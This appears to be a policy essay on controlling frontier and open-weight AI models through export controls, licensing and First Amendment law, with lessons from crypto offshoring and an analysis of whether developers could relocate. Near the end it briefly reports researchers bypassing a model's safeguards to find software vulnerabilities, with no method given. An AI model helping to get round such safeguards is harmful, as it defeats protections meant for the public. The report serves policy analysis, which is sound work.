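A country can also try to stop dangerous foreign models from being built. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but that export controls can work at the right points. Chips are the obvious point to control. An analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* expects the November 2026 rule on rented chips to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". But DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If that succeeds, the American rule will have slowed Chinese developers without giving Washington lasting power to stop them.

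American companies can also make their models harder to copy. Officials accuse Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October 2026 that new defences had cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. That figure is Anthropic's own, and it's unclear how much losing this text will hinder distillation. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for company-based thresholds, now works at OpenAI, which would gain from treating Chinese progress as theft. He nevertheless wrote that distillation could not explain away the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

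The Treasury secretary has threatened to put Chinese model developers on the Entity List, but by mid-October the government had not listed any of them over distillation. A listing would not stop a company from publishing weights or, by itself, stop an American from downloading them.

All these controls impede developers because of their nationality. To serve a safety requirement, they would have to exempt developers that meet it, for example by granting chip licences to a foreign developer that submits an acceptable safety case before it releases a model's weights. No current American control includes such an exemption.

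### China's draft controls on its own models

China's government has more power over Chinese open models than any other government. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. A developer would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. The draft would also prohibit exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, as Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports.

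The parameter test matters most for now. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, and none trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Chinese developers often use designs that activate only part of a large model for each task, which keeps compute low as the parameter count grows.

Relying on China's proposed export controls for safety would be a mistake. They do not cover weights that are already public, so developers have a reason to publish large models before the final rules take effect. The Straits Times reports that open-source exports would get streamlined treatment, including automatic licences. Shivam (2026) says in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft does not cover API access. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can stop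 the outflow of models, not that it has decided to.

The consultation closed on 15 November. The commerce ministry has cited the risk that criminals or other non-state groups could use models to attack critical infrastructure, a concern foreign regulators share. But Beijing would decide each application and could refuse a harmless model for commercial or diplomatic reasons.

### Free speech and American rules on publication

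An American rule against publishing weights without approval could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

The nearest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Weights are probably further from ordinary speech than source code is, since nobody writes them by hand or can read an argument in them, but researchers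 do publish and study them to learn how models work.

The burden of proof sharpens the conflict. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a law requiring a censor's approval before a film could be shown. The Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof, decide quickly and go to court promptly if it wants to forbid the film. An affirmative safety requirement does nearly the reverse, because the developer must prove that its model is safe and can't release it if the regulator doesn't respond.

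The government could answer that a safety requirement is not censorship because it does not depend on any message in the weights. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that permits for events in a public park did not need the *Freedman* procedure because the permit rule did not depend on what people said there. The Court still required clear standards and access to the courts. A precise definition of the dangerous capabilities would help a safety law meet the requirement for clear standards, but a law that required models to be "acceptably safe" without defining the term might fail it.

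Foreigners outside the United States generally have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive foreign publications under *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A ban on downloading could therefore be open to challenge even if a ban on Larkfield's uploading were not. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Court relied on Congress's concern about a foreign adversary collecting Americans' data, which hardly applies to a model people run on their own machines.

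Duties on hosts and product makers are legally safer because they regulate running a service and selling a product, and leave researchers free to publish and read. If Congress wants to control publication itself, it may have to accept a short deadline after which the government must persuade a judge. The law would then not be a full affirmative requirement for publication.

Past American rules have mostly avoided the problem. The Biden administration's diffusion rule controlled only closed weights, and Just Security cites the backlash against SB 1047, an earlier Californian safety bill, as an example of why it left out open weights. Its article argues that export controls on open models would not fully contain them and that governments should make the way a developer releases a model depend on the model's risk, which is close to the reasoning behind a safety case.

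### Would foreign models simply replace domestic ones?

Opponents of a proof requirement argue that it would stop domestic developers from publishing weights while foreign developers continued to do so. They say users would get the same abilities from a foreign model, and the country would lose an industry without becoming safer. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, adds that China's free models create dependence, because Chinese companies then sell products and services around them.

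There is some evidence that users switch to foreign open-weight models when American ones are restricted. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the US government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models in June, and advertised it as a model without borders. Lawfare calls this the market's reply. The timing is weak evidence, because Z.ai must have trained the model long before. The same is true of the model built on Qwen that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a day later. Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 is better evidence, because the company had tried American models first and their safeguards had blocked it.

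Chinese developers took the lead in open models while no American law required proof of safety, so such a requirement cannot have caused their lead. A new requirement might also make little difference to the American companies trying to catch up. Reflection AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia, released an open model called Beam in October 2026. Beam activates 23 billion parameters at a time, and training compute depends on active parameters. Even if Reflection had trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the usual formula would give only about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, plus whatever it used for later reinforcement learning. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not cover Beam.

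A threshold low enough to cover the Chinese models would be harder on domestic developers, because they would obey the rules and many foreign developers would not. The duties on hosts and product makers would then matter a great deal, because a bank that may not use any unlisted model can't replace an unapproved American model with an unapproved Chinese one. A domestic developer with an approved safety case would have an advantage in that market. Hobbyists, researchers and criminals could still switch, so the opponents are largely right about them.

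Supporters also reply that, because of the lag, domestic restrictions can still delay the spread of new abilities. Suppose Larkfield had stayed at home and the regulator had refused to let it publish a model as strong as the best closed ones. If foreign open models trail by four to eight months, the refusal would keep that level of ability out of general circulation for about as long. But if Larkfield's model were no better than the best Chinese open model, the refusal would cause no delay. The argument therefore supports strict rules for publishing frontier models but gives little support for restricting weaker ones.

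Defenders can use those months to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI have given security firms early access to models that find software flaws. In July 2026 the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, and Uren thinks AI tools probably found them. Half a year is enough time to repair a lot of software, though many hospitals install updates slowly. Six months is probably too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine against a new pathogen.

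Governments can also still control large-scale hosting after a model's weights are published. The four servers that cost $80 an hour run one copy of a large model. A service with millions of users needs thousands of chips, and some company has to own and power them and collect the money. A criminal who wants to run a very large number of agents at once also needs computing on that scale, although stolen cloud accounts and foreign data centres would help. Rules for hosts can therefore limit harms that grow with the amount of computing, such as mass fraud. They do much less against a model that could explain to one person how to make a pathogen, because that takes a single copy and a few hours.

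## Learning from the offshoring of crypto businesses

The offshoring of crypto businesses only partly supports the view that a safety requirement would drive AI developers abroad, though people who hold that view often cite it. After China banned crypto mining in 2021, mining machines left the country within months, but many others seem to have stayed illegally. Several large exchanges settled offshore, but they were easier for regulators to reach than they had claimed. By 2023, American firms were warning that stricter enforcement would push the rest of the industry offshore, as Fortune's *As the crypto industry warns of offshoring, Binance represents the worst-case scenario* (2023) notes.

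### China's mining ban

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers until one of them solves a puzzle and earns new coins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. Anyone can estimate the worldwide hashrate from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, but locating the machines is harder. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gets its location data from mining pools, in which miners combine their machines and share the winnings.

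The Chinese government's June 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is probably the closest thing to a natural experiment in moving computation on a large scale.

| Share of worldwide hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | About 0 | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | About 1.6% |
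| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The first three columns are Cambridge figures. The last comes from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), published by Luxor, which sells services to miners, so it is not strictly comparable.

Part of the exodus came before the ban. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share of bitcoin mining had already fallen from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021. The sample covered only about 37 per cent of the network, but the trend is too large to ignore. Anyone who compares only 2019 with 2022 will attribute to the ban a decline that began before it. Chinese miners also had practice at moving. Many moved their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan every year for the rainy season, when hydropower there was cheap, and Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to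 61 per cent during the 2020 season.

*Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) reports that the worldwide hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June 2021 and then rose by 20 per cent over July and August. If that rise was measured from the June level, the network recovered about a third of its loss in two months. By 21 December, less than six months after its low point, it had almost fully recovered. Relocated machines account for only some of the recovery, because miners were also buying new ones.

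The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's data show almost no Bitcoin mining in China in July and August, then 22 per cent of the world total in September. The Centre considers a real comeback on that scale within one month unlikely (*Bitcoin mining*, 2022). It thinks many miners had probably never stopped, and had hidden their location with VPNs or other foreign relays. Such relays also explain why its data show mining in Germany and Ireland, where it knows of no significant activity.

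By January 2022 the network was about as big as before the ban, and China's share was 21 per cent. Its share had been 46 per cent in April 2021 and, judging by the size of the June drop, about 38 per cent just before the ban. So roughly half of China's mining capacity was still running in the country seven months after the government prohibited mining.

Some Bitcoin mining still takes place in China. Philpot estimates the country's hashrate in mid-2026 at about 115 EH/s, nearly as much as the whole world's in August 2021, though newer machines do far more work per watt. At an assumed 25 joules per trillion guesses, that takes about 2.9 gigawatts, as much power as 19 of the 150-megawatt clusters described earlier. If the estimate is even roughly right, the Chinese government, which has unusually tight control of its economy, has either failed to find gigawatts of illegal computing or let some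 of it run.

The miners who left did not always find a stable place to operate. Kazakhstan's share of Bitcoin mining more than doubled between April and August 2021. Power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown followed, and the government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had fallen to eleventh place. The Cambridge Centre also cites research suggesting that the miners' move made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse, so it seems to have defeated one possible purpose of a ban.

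Chinese crypto miners could only stop, leave or hide, but an AI developer facing a safety requirement can also comply. The speed of the miners' departure is therefore closer to an upper limit on how fast an industry with portable machines moves than to a forecast of how it would react to a rule it can meet.

### Exchanges that claimed to be elsewhere

Crypto exchanges are a better guide to what happens when a company moves on paper but keeps its customers.

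| Exchange | Declared home | American connection | How US authorities reached it | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitMEX | Seychelles | Traders, offices and one founder | Civil suit, indictments and an arrest in Massachusetts | $100 million civil penalty, $10 million from each founder, and a $100 million criminal fine that a pardon cancelled |
| Binance | None | Trading firms and private users | Civil suit and criminal investigation | $4.3 billion; founder resigned |
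| FTX | Bahamas | Investors, lenders and a US affiliate | Arrest and extradition by the Bahamas | 25 years in prison for its founder |

BitMEX, a crypto exchange that opened in 2014, let customers bet on crypto prices with borrowed money. US law required it to register and to identify its American customers, but it asked only for an email address. BitMEX knew that Americans used VPNs to get around its blocks, according to Baker McKenzie's *BitMEX Settles with U.S. Government for $100 Million* (2021). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, alleged that much of the exchange's volume and profit came from the American market, as Money Laundering News' *Incorporating in the Seychelles but Allegedly Operating in the U.S. Spells Trouble* (2020) reports.

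Prosecutors alleged that BitMEX's founders chose the Seychelles because they expected lighter regulation there. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founders And Executives Of Off-Shore Cryptocurrency Derivatives Exchange Charged*, one of them boasted that bribing the authorities there cost only "a coconut". The choice did not protect the founders from US penalties, and they paid $10 million each, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders BitMEX’s Three Co-Founders to Pay* (2022). The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders BitMEX to Pay $100 Million* (2021) thanks regulators in the Seychelles, Hong Kong and Bermuda for their help. BitMEX certified that it had verified all its active users, blocked Americans and closed its US operations apart from some technical staff.

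The authorities eventually got the conduct they wanted from BitMEX, but the cost to the exchange was modest. According to the CFTC's complaint, BitMEX had collected more than $1 billion in fees, so the $130 million in civil penalties came to at most 13 per cent of that. The exchange had also operated unlawfully for almost six years before anyone sued.

The criminal case took longer still. BitMEX pleaded guilty in July 2024, and a judge fined it another $100 million in January 2025. It had also lied to a bank about a subsidiary to move millions of dollars through the US financial system, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Global Cryptocurrency Exchange BitMEX Fined $100 Million For Violating Bank Secrecy Act*. In March 2025, President Trump pardoned the founders, an employee and the company itself. The Intercept's *Trump Just Pardoned … a Corporation?* (2025) reports that BitMEX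 had not yet paid the fine and that the pardon came hours before the deadline.

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, declared no headquarters. It long argued that US law did not apply because it had no headquarters in America, and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, claimed that its headquarters were wherever he was, according to WHDH's *CEO of world’s largest cryptocurrency exchange pleads guilty to money laundering violations*. The CFTC sued Binance in March 2023. The agency's chairman said that "no location, or claimed lack of location" would prevent it from protecting American investors, NBC DFW reports.

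Binance's own messages weakened its argument. One Chicago trading firm accounted for 12 per cent of its volume in 2020, and Zhao told staff to make sure the firm did not connect from an American internet address. The compliance chief allegedly wrote that "on the surface we cannot be seen to have US users". Blockworks' *7 Damning Quotes From the CFTC Binance Lawsuit* reproduces both exchanges from the complaint. According to Forkast, Zhao replied publicly that Binance blocked Americans by nationality, internet address, mobile carrier, bank card and other means. If so, the company could identify its American users, which makes the alleged exceptions for its best customers harder to excuse.

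In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking laws on money laundering, money transmission and sanctions, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). Axios' *Binance CEO "CZ" steps down, pleads guilty to U.S. money laundering violations* (2023) puts the whole settlement at $4.3 billion. That is about three times the $1.35 billion in fees that the CFTC made Binance give up, so the penalty exceeded the gain, unlike at BitMEX. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, had been living in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty. The company probably valued its access to dollars, banks and large trading firms more than his safety from extradition. Zhao served four months in prison, and Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

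FTX is weaker evidence about avoiding American rules. In 2021 it moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas, which had recently created a licence for crypto firms. Its main exchange officially excluded Americans, who could use a separate company, FTX US. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Bahamian police arrested its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a month later. He left for New York nine days after his arrest. Coin360 mentions his 25-year sentence, which was for fraud, not for operating without a licence. Few governments would shelter someone accused of stealing customers' money, but a host government might well shelter a profitable AI company that had merely failed to file a safety case abroad.

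### Did the industry leave the United States?

The usual evidence that crypto has been leaving the United States comes from the annual reports of Electric Capital, a venture firm that invests in crypto. It estimates that the US share of open-source crypto developers fell from roughly two-fifths in 2018 to about a quarter in 2023 and about a fifth in 2024.

The American share of developers can fall without any developers leaving. If the number of developers worldwide doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 while the American share fell from 40 to 25 per cent, the number in the United States would still rise from 4,000 to 5,000. Programming has grown quickly in India and other countries for reasons unrelated to American crypto enforcement, and the American share began falling years before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the largest exchanges in 2023.

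The figures also cover only people who write public code and list a location in their profiles, so they miss most staff of exchanges and anyone who prefers not to say where they live. Electric Capital's investments would benefit from friendlier rules, though that doesn't make its figures wrong. To show that American rules drove developers out, someone would have to follow individuals over time.

Well-known crypto firms seem to have expanded abroad more than they have left the United States. Ripple, a San Francisco payments company, said in 2020 that it might move to a country with clearer rules, but it is still in San Francisco. Coinbase's chief executive made a similar threat in April 2023. A month later the company opened a derivatives exchange in Bermuda for foreign customers, but it kept its American business. Another exchange, Bittrex, did stop serving Americans that spring and blamed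 regulation. These are only examples, and they leave out start-ups whose founders never considered the United States.

Developers are likely to respond to a safety law by following the pattern of the Bermuda exchange. A developer that threatens to leave may instead put the restricted activity in a foreign affiliate, so the scope clause proposed earlier covers entities the developer controls.

### Licensing in Europe

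The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) is closer to an affirmative requirement than anything in the American cases. Before an exchange serves EU customers, it must obtain authorisation by supplying evidence about its management, capital and protection of customers' assets. The rule has applied to exchanges since 30 December 2024, with transition periods that ended by 1 July 2026 at the latest. A licence from one member state is valid in all of them.

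Many of the big exchanges applied for EU licences. Coinbase chose Luxembourg, Kraken chose Ireland, OKX chose Malta, and Dubai-based Bybit set up a European office in Vienna. Licensing brought part of these firms' business under EU regulation. This list leaves out small firms that closed or went elsewhere because they could not afford to apply, so it does not show how much business the EU lost.

MiCA produced arbitrage inside the EU because firms could choose which national regulator would examine them. In July 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed how Malta had licensed one provider and found that the Maltese regulator should have been more thorough. France later threatened to stop recognising licences from other member states. A group of countries that accept each other's safety cases could run into the same problem, since a developer would file with the least demanding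 regulator. The EU avoided this for general-purpose AI by making the Commission the supervisor.

Tether issues the largest stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. It did not seek a licence under the EU's MiCA regulation, and objected to holding a large part of its reserves as bank deposits. Exchanges then stopped offering the token to EU customers, and in 2025 Tether moved its headquarters to El Salvador, where it had obtained a licence. The reserve rule would have affected the token worldwide, because one pool of reserves backs every unit. A duty that changes how a developer trains a model would similarly affect the model worldwide.

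### The American reversal

After January 2025 the US government changed course. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, and by April the administration had halted or dropped 14 cases against crypto companies, according to a critic at the consumer group Public Citizen quoted in The Intercept. In July Trump signed a law that lets companies issue stablecoins under federal supervision.

Some crypto business later returned to the United States. In February 2025 an OKX company pleaded guilty to serving Americans without a licence and agreed to pay more than $500 million. Two months later OKX opened an American exchange with a regional headquarters in California. Tether announced a separate token for the American market that a US bank would issue. Both companies wanted American customers. Enforcement had become looser, and the new law also gave issuers a clear route to approval.

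The reversal had no visible effect on where miners run their machines. The US share of the hashrate was 37.8 per cent in January 2022. It was the same in late 2025, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), and 36.7 per cent in mid-2026. Philpot attributes the latest fall mainly to the low price of Bitcoin and to miners converting their sites to AI. Mining was never the main target of American enforcement, so the hashrate figures are only weak evidence that friendly policy doesn't attract firms.

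### How far frontier AI resembles crypto

| Feature | Bitcoin mining | Crypto exchange | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | From one machine upwards | Mostly software and rented servers | About $4 billion for 100,000 chips |
| Hardware suppliers | One Chinese company dominates | Ordinary server makers | Mostly Nvidia, under US export law |
| Staff | A few technicians per site | Up to thousands, often in many countries | Scarce specialists, mostly in a few cities |
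| Dependence on banks | Low, since miners earn coins | High wherever customers deposit dollars | High for raising money, moderate for daily business |
| Anonymity of users | Miners can hide behind relays | High until the exchange checks identities | Low for business customers, complete for downloaded weights |
| Home-state interest | China wanted the miners gone | The Seychelles had little to defend | Governments compete to attract developers |

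The cost of electricity explains much of why miners move. Electricity makes up over 80 per cent of their cash operating costs, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*. In the earlier example of a training run, electricity came to under 5 per cent of the rental cost. According to CoinGeek, the report also notes that AI requires "significantly greater capital expenditure" than mining.

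But the Chinese miners had to ship or sell their machines, while Larkfield could rent a foreign cluster. So although the miners needed months to move, a regulator could not safely assume it would get that much warning before training runs went abroad.

The survival of covert mining in China is a poor guide to whether covert AI training could survive. Each mining machine makes its guesses independently, so a thousand machines in scattered sheds earn about as much as a thousand in one hall. Chips that train a model have to exchange updates, which makes small hidden sites much less useful. Running finished models is more like mining, because separate copies can work alone. A government that banned a downloaded model should expect underground use, much like the mining that continued in China after the 2021 ban.

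Control of hardware could give a regulator more power over AI than China had over crypto mining. Bitmain, a Chinese company, holds 82 per cent of the market for mining machines, according to the Cambridge figure cited in CryptoRank's *US dominates BTC mining with 75.4% share*. China could have tried to use this dominance to limit mining abroad, but its ban applied to mining at home, and the machines could still leave the country. The United States already restricts where Nvidia's best chips go. A dominant supplier helps a government prevent relocation only if the government controls exports with that aim.

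American authorities had strong leverage over the exchanges because customers needed banks to turn dollars into coins and back. The authorities could also use well-established criminal laws, under which the BitMEX founders faced up to five years in prison on each count, although they received home confinement or probation. An AI developer depends less on banks from day to day, and the state AI laws now in force rely mainly on civil penalties. The legislature would have to make failing to file a safety case a serious offence before prosecutors could pursue a developer for it as they pursued Binance.

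Anonymity is less of an obstacle with AI services. Zhao's list of checks shows how much a company can find out about where its customers are if it wants to, and a developer that sells to businesses also has contracts and invoices. A law could make developers run such checks and keep the results. Larkfield then could not claim, as BitMEX did, that it didn't know about its local users, but none of these measures would help with published weights.

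The home state's attitude is probably the largest difference between the crypto cases and Larkfield's. The Seychelles helped the CFTC, and the Bahamas extradited Bankman-Fried. A government that had attracted Larkfield with land, power and public money would have reason to refuse both assistance and extradition. The pardons are a further warning, because the country that won those cases then gave up the result. A pardon can cancel a developer's fine, but it does not approve the developer's safety case, so a rule requiring hosts and resellers to check for approval would remain effective unless the regulator itself started approving everything.

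An AI regulator may also have less time to act than crypto regulators had. BitMEX could start identifying its customers in its seventh year and still comply from then on. If Larkfield published a dangerous model and the authorities took six years to reach a settlement, copies of the model would still be in circulation even after the company paid in full.

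## Judging whether frontier AI developers would relocate

People who warn that a safety requirement would drive AI developers abroad usually don't distinguish between moving headquarters, researchers, computation and product launches.

| Move | What the developer does | What stands in its way | Recent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Sets up a parent company abroad and moves its executives there | Tax, investors and the home government | None known at the frontier |
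| Research staff | Opens or enlarges a foreign laboratory | Visas, families and rival employers nearby | Anthropic's new London office |
| Computation | Rents or builds a data centre abroad | Supplies of chips and power | OpenAI's planned cluster in Abu Dhabi |
| Product launches | Delays or blocks a product in one country | Lost sales | Image models that Meta withheld from the EU |

In spring 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its main British data-centre project, and blamed energy costs and emerging AI regulation, according to Quinn in the trade publication DIGIT. A week later it announced a permanent London office with room for 544 people, up from about 200 staff in the city. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reports that OpenAI wants London to be its largest research hub outside the US. Energy prices explain the two decisions better than regulation does, since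 researchers need little electricity and a British safety law could cover both the data centre and the office.

### What keeps a developer where it is

The best recent figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes Anthropic as a Delaware company with its main offices in San Francisco.

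Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* in the newsletter thezvi. The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London* reports that the company has taken London offices for 800 people, roughly four times its headcount there. Even those offices would have room for only about 15 per cent of its current workforce. Researchers who preferred to stay in San Francisco could join a competitor within days, because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. A developer that moved its headquarters would probably lose many of them.

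Visa policy can either discourage or encourage relocation. In 2022 data from the think tank MacroPolo, American and Chinese universities had each produced over a third of the leading AI researchers at US institutions. A Chinese researcher who is waiting for permanent residence has a reason to stay in the US, but one who loses a visa has to work in another country. Anthropic lists visa decisions that could affect its staff among its political risks, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. A government that used visas to punish a developer would weaken the developer's reasons to stay.

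Anthropic could pay for a move, since it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But by 30 September it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its reserves would cover about 15 per cent of that, so it needs revenue, lenders and shareholders for the rest. Its planned listing on New York's Nasdaq exchange could raise as much as $100 billion, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports. British officials drew up a proposal for a dual listing that would include London, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, but PYMNTS cites a person familiar with the talks who thought it unlikely. Moving valuable intellectual property to a foreign parent also normally triggers a US tax bill, which is another obstacle.

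No ally could quickly replace Anthropic's computing. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* compares the million or so chips in one Amazon project for Anthropic with about 57,000 in all of Europe's public AI supercomputers. This overstates the gap somewhat because it omits private European data centres. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. One month's payment would rent enough chips for about 18 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the price assumed earlier. A developer can therefore move a training run even though it can't easily move all its computing.

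Anthropic's cloud partners have a financial interest in where it is based. According to figures in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, it has committed to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft about $269 billion over the next seven to ten years, and much of its computing spending is non-cancelable. Amazon and Google are also among its largest shareholders. The contracts matter because all three companies are American and would have to obey a US order to cut Anthropic off. They would not by themselves keep its headquarters in San Francisco, because it could also pay them from London.

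Government contracts give developers a weaker reason to stay in the United States than it may appear. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. That status bars a company from work for the Pentagon and for other defence contractors. Anthropic was still in San Francisco eight months later, so losing the government's favour had not made it relocate.

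Anthropic's customers are more important to it. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each pay it at least $100,000 a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and five customers account for about a quarter of its revenue. Most customers could keep buying from Anthropic if it moved abroad, unless the US government stopped them.

### What moving would be worth

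How much Larkfield would gain by relocating depends on its home government's rules. If home companies need approval before training, while foreign companies that sell in the country need it only before release, Larkfield would save roughly $2.25 billion per model by becoming a foreign company. This is because, in the earlier example, a three-month review cost it $3 billion if it delayed the launch worldwide and $750 million if it delayed only the launch in the large market.

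With one new model a year, a move that cost Larkfield six months' profit, or $6 billion, would pay for itself in under three years. If the home government cut off its chips and cloud services for two years, the move would cost $24 billion and take more than ten years to pay off. Larkfield would also have fallen far behind its competitors by then.

A developer doesn't need to relocate if the law doesn't cover its foreign affiliates, because renting chips abroad through an affiliate saves the same $2.25 billion at far less cost. If the law does cover affiliates, the legislature can still remove most of the incentive to move the whole company by also requiring foreign developers to get approval before training any model they want to sell locally.

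### The argument that American companies can't leave

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026) argues that the president could block a departure and probably would. A company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property to escape American control completely, and the president can obstruct most of this without asking Congress.

A company that ships its own chips abroad is exporting them under US rules, so the government can require a licence and refuse to grant it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president declare an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, then freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Anyone who breaks either set of rules can go to prison, including people at cloud companies, banks and shippers who help a developer relocate.

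Redwood Research thinks a secret departure would be practically impossible. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier company would have to move millions out of well-known data centres. If the company left its chips behind, it would struggle to buy more, because the US could press chipmakers that depend on American equipment and software not to supply it. Any bank that does business in the US would also avoid the company.

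Redwood Research also argues that a developer's departure would cause a political uproar, as if the arms maker Lockheed Martin had announced a move to Canada. It expects officials of both parties to support blocking the departure, and concludes that developers can't credibly threaten to relocate.

The argument about chips is strong, but the argument about money and weights needs more qualification. IEEPA exempts the exchange of information and informational materials, except for some material under export control. In 2020 two federal courts relied on this exemption when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that weights are information too, though no court has decided that.

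Redwood Research also says that moving the intellectual property would be illegal. But the diffusion rule's control on weights no longer applies, so the move would probably be illegal only if the government issued a specific order against it. A developer that serves foreign customers from nearby data centres may already have copies of its weights abroad. An order could stop it from sending its next model abroad but would not bring those copies back.

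### Ways around the blockade

Redwood Research describes a company that wants to escape all American control, but a developer that only wants to avoid a safety law can do so with a much less extensive move.

A frontier developer could shift its business abroad gradually, without any single step looking like a departure. Leicht agrees that no group of allies could take over a frontier developer at once, but suggests how they could attract a sizeable minority of its computing and business. The allies would give it government contracts, invest in it through pension and sovereign wealth funds, relax copyright and data protection rules for training, and let it build power plants and data centres quickly.

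Redwood Research expects a backlash against gradual moves too. But the US government has so far been fairly relaxed about computing abroad. It supported the Abu Dhabi project, and its November 2026 chip rule makes it easier for data centres with an American parent to get chips in countries such as Malaysia. A company that became foreign would lose that advantage, so the rule encourages companies to keep their headquarters in the US while moving computing abroad.

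Researchers can also leave and found a new company. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers started Mistral in Paris in 2023, and Yann LeCun, previously Meta's chief AI scientist, based his company AMI Labs there. Regulation was not the reason in either case. Redwood Research accepts that people can leave but doubts that they would remember enough to compete. Mistral's record partly supports this, since it has not caught up with the American leaders. However, a developer can build something dangerous without leading the field. If a model that is a year behind can still help someone make a pathogen, a law that cannot reach new companies abroad has a significant gap.

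The United States would find it awkward to punish an ally for hosting a relocated developer. Redwood Research expects the US government to limit itself to measures such as prosecuting executives and cutting off cloud services, but notes that the government has pressured allies before, for instance over Iran. A developer trying to escape a safety requirement would gain little by moving to a country with the same one, and the EU would be an unlikely choice for a developer seeking lighter rules. The Gulf states look more plausible because they have money and are building large data centres, but they need American export licences for their chips.

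The biggest problem is probably a permissive administration, because the president who would have to block a departure might dislike the safety law as much as the developer does. The White House has already helped to defeat Utah's frontier AI bill. If a developer threatened to leave, such an administration could weaken the law instead of blocking the move, and the developer would get what it wanted without relocating. Redwood Research may therefore be wrong that the threat is useless, even if relocation is as impractical as it claims.

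### The order of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it can act against a domestic developer. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected security partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

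Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the government's testers considered Anthropic's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

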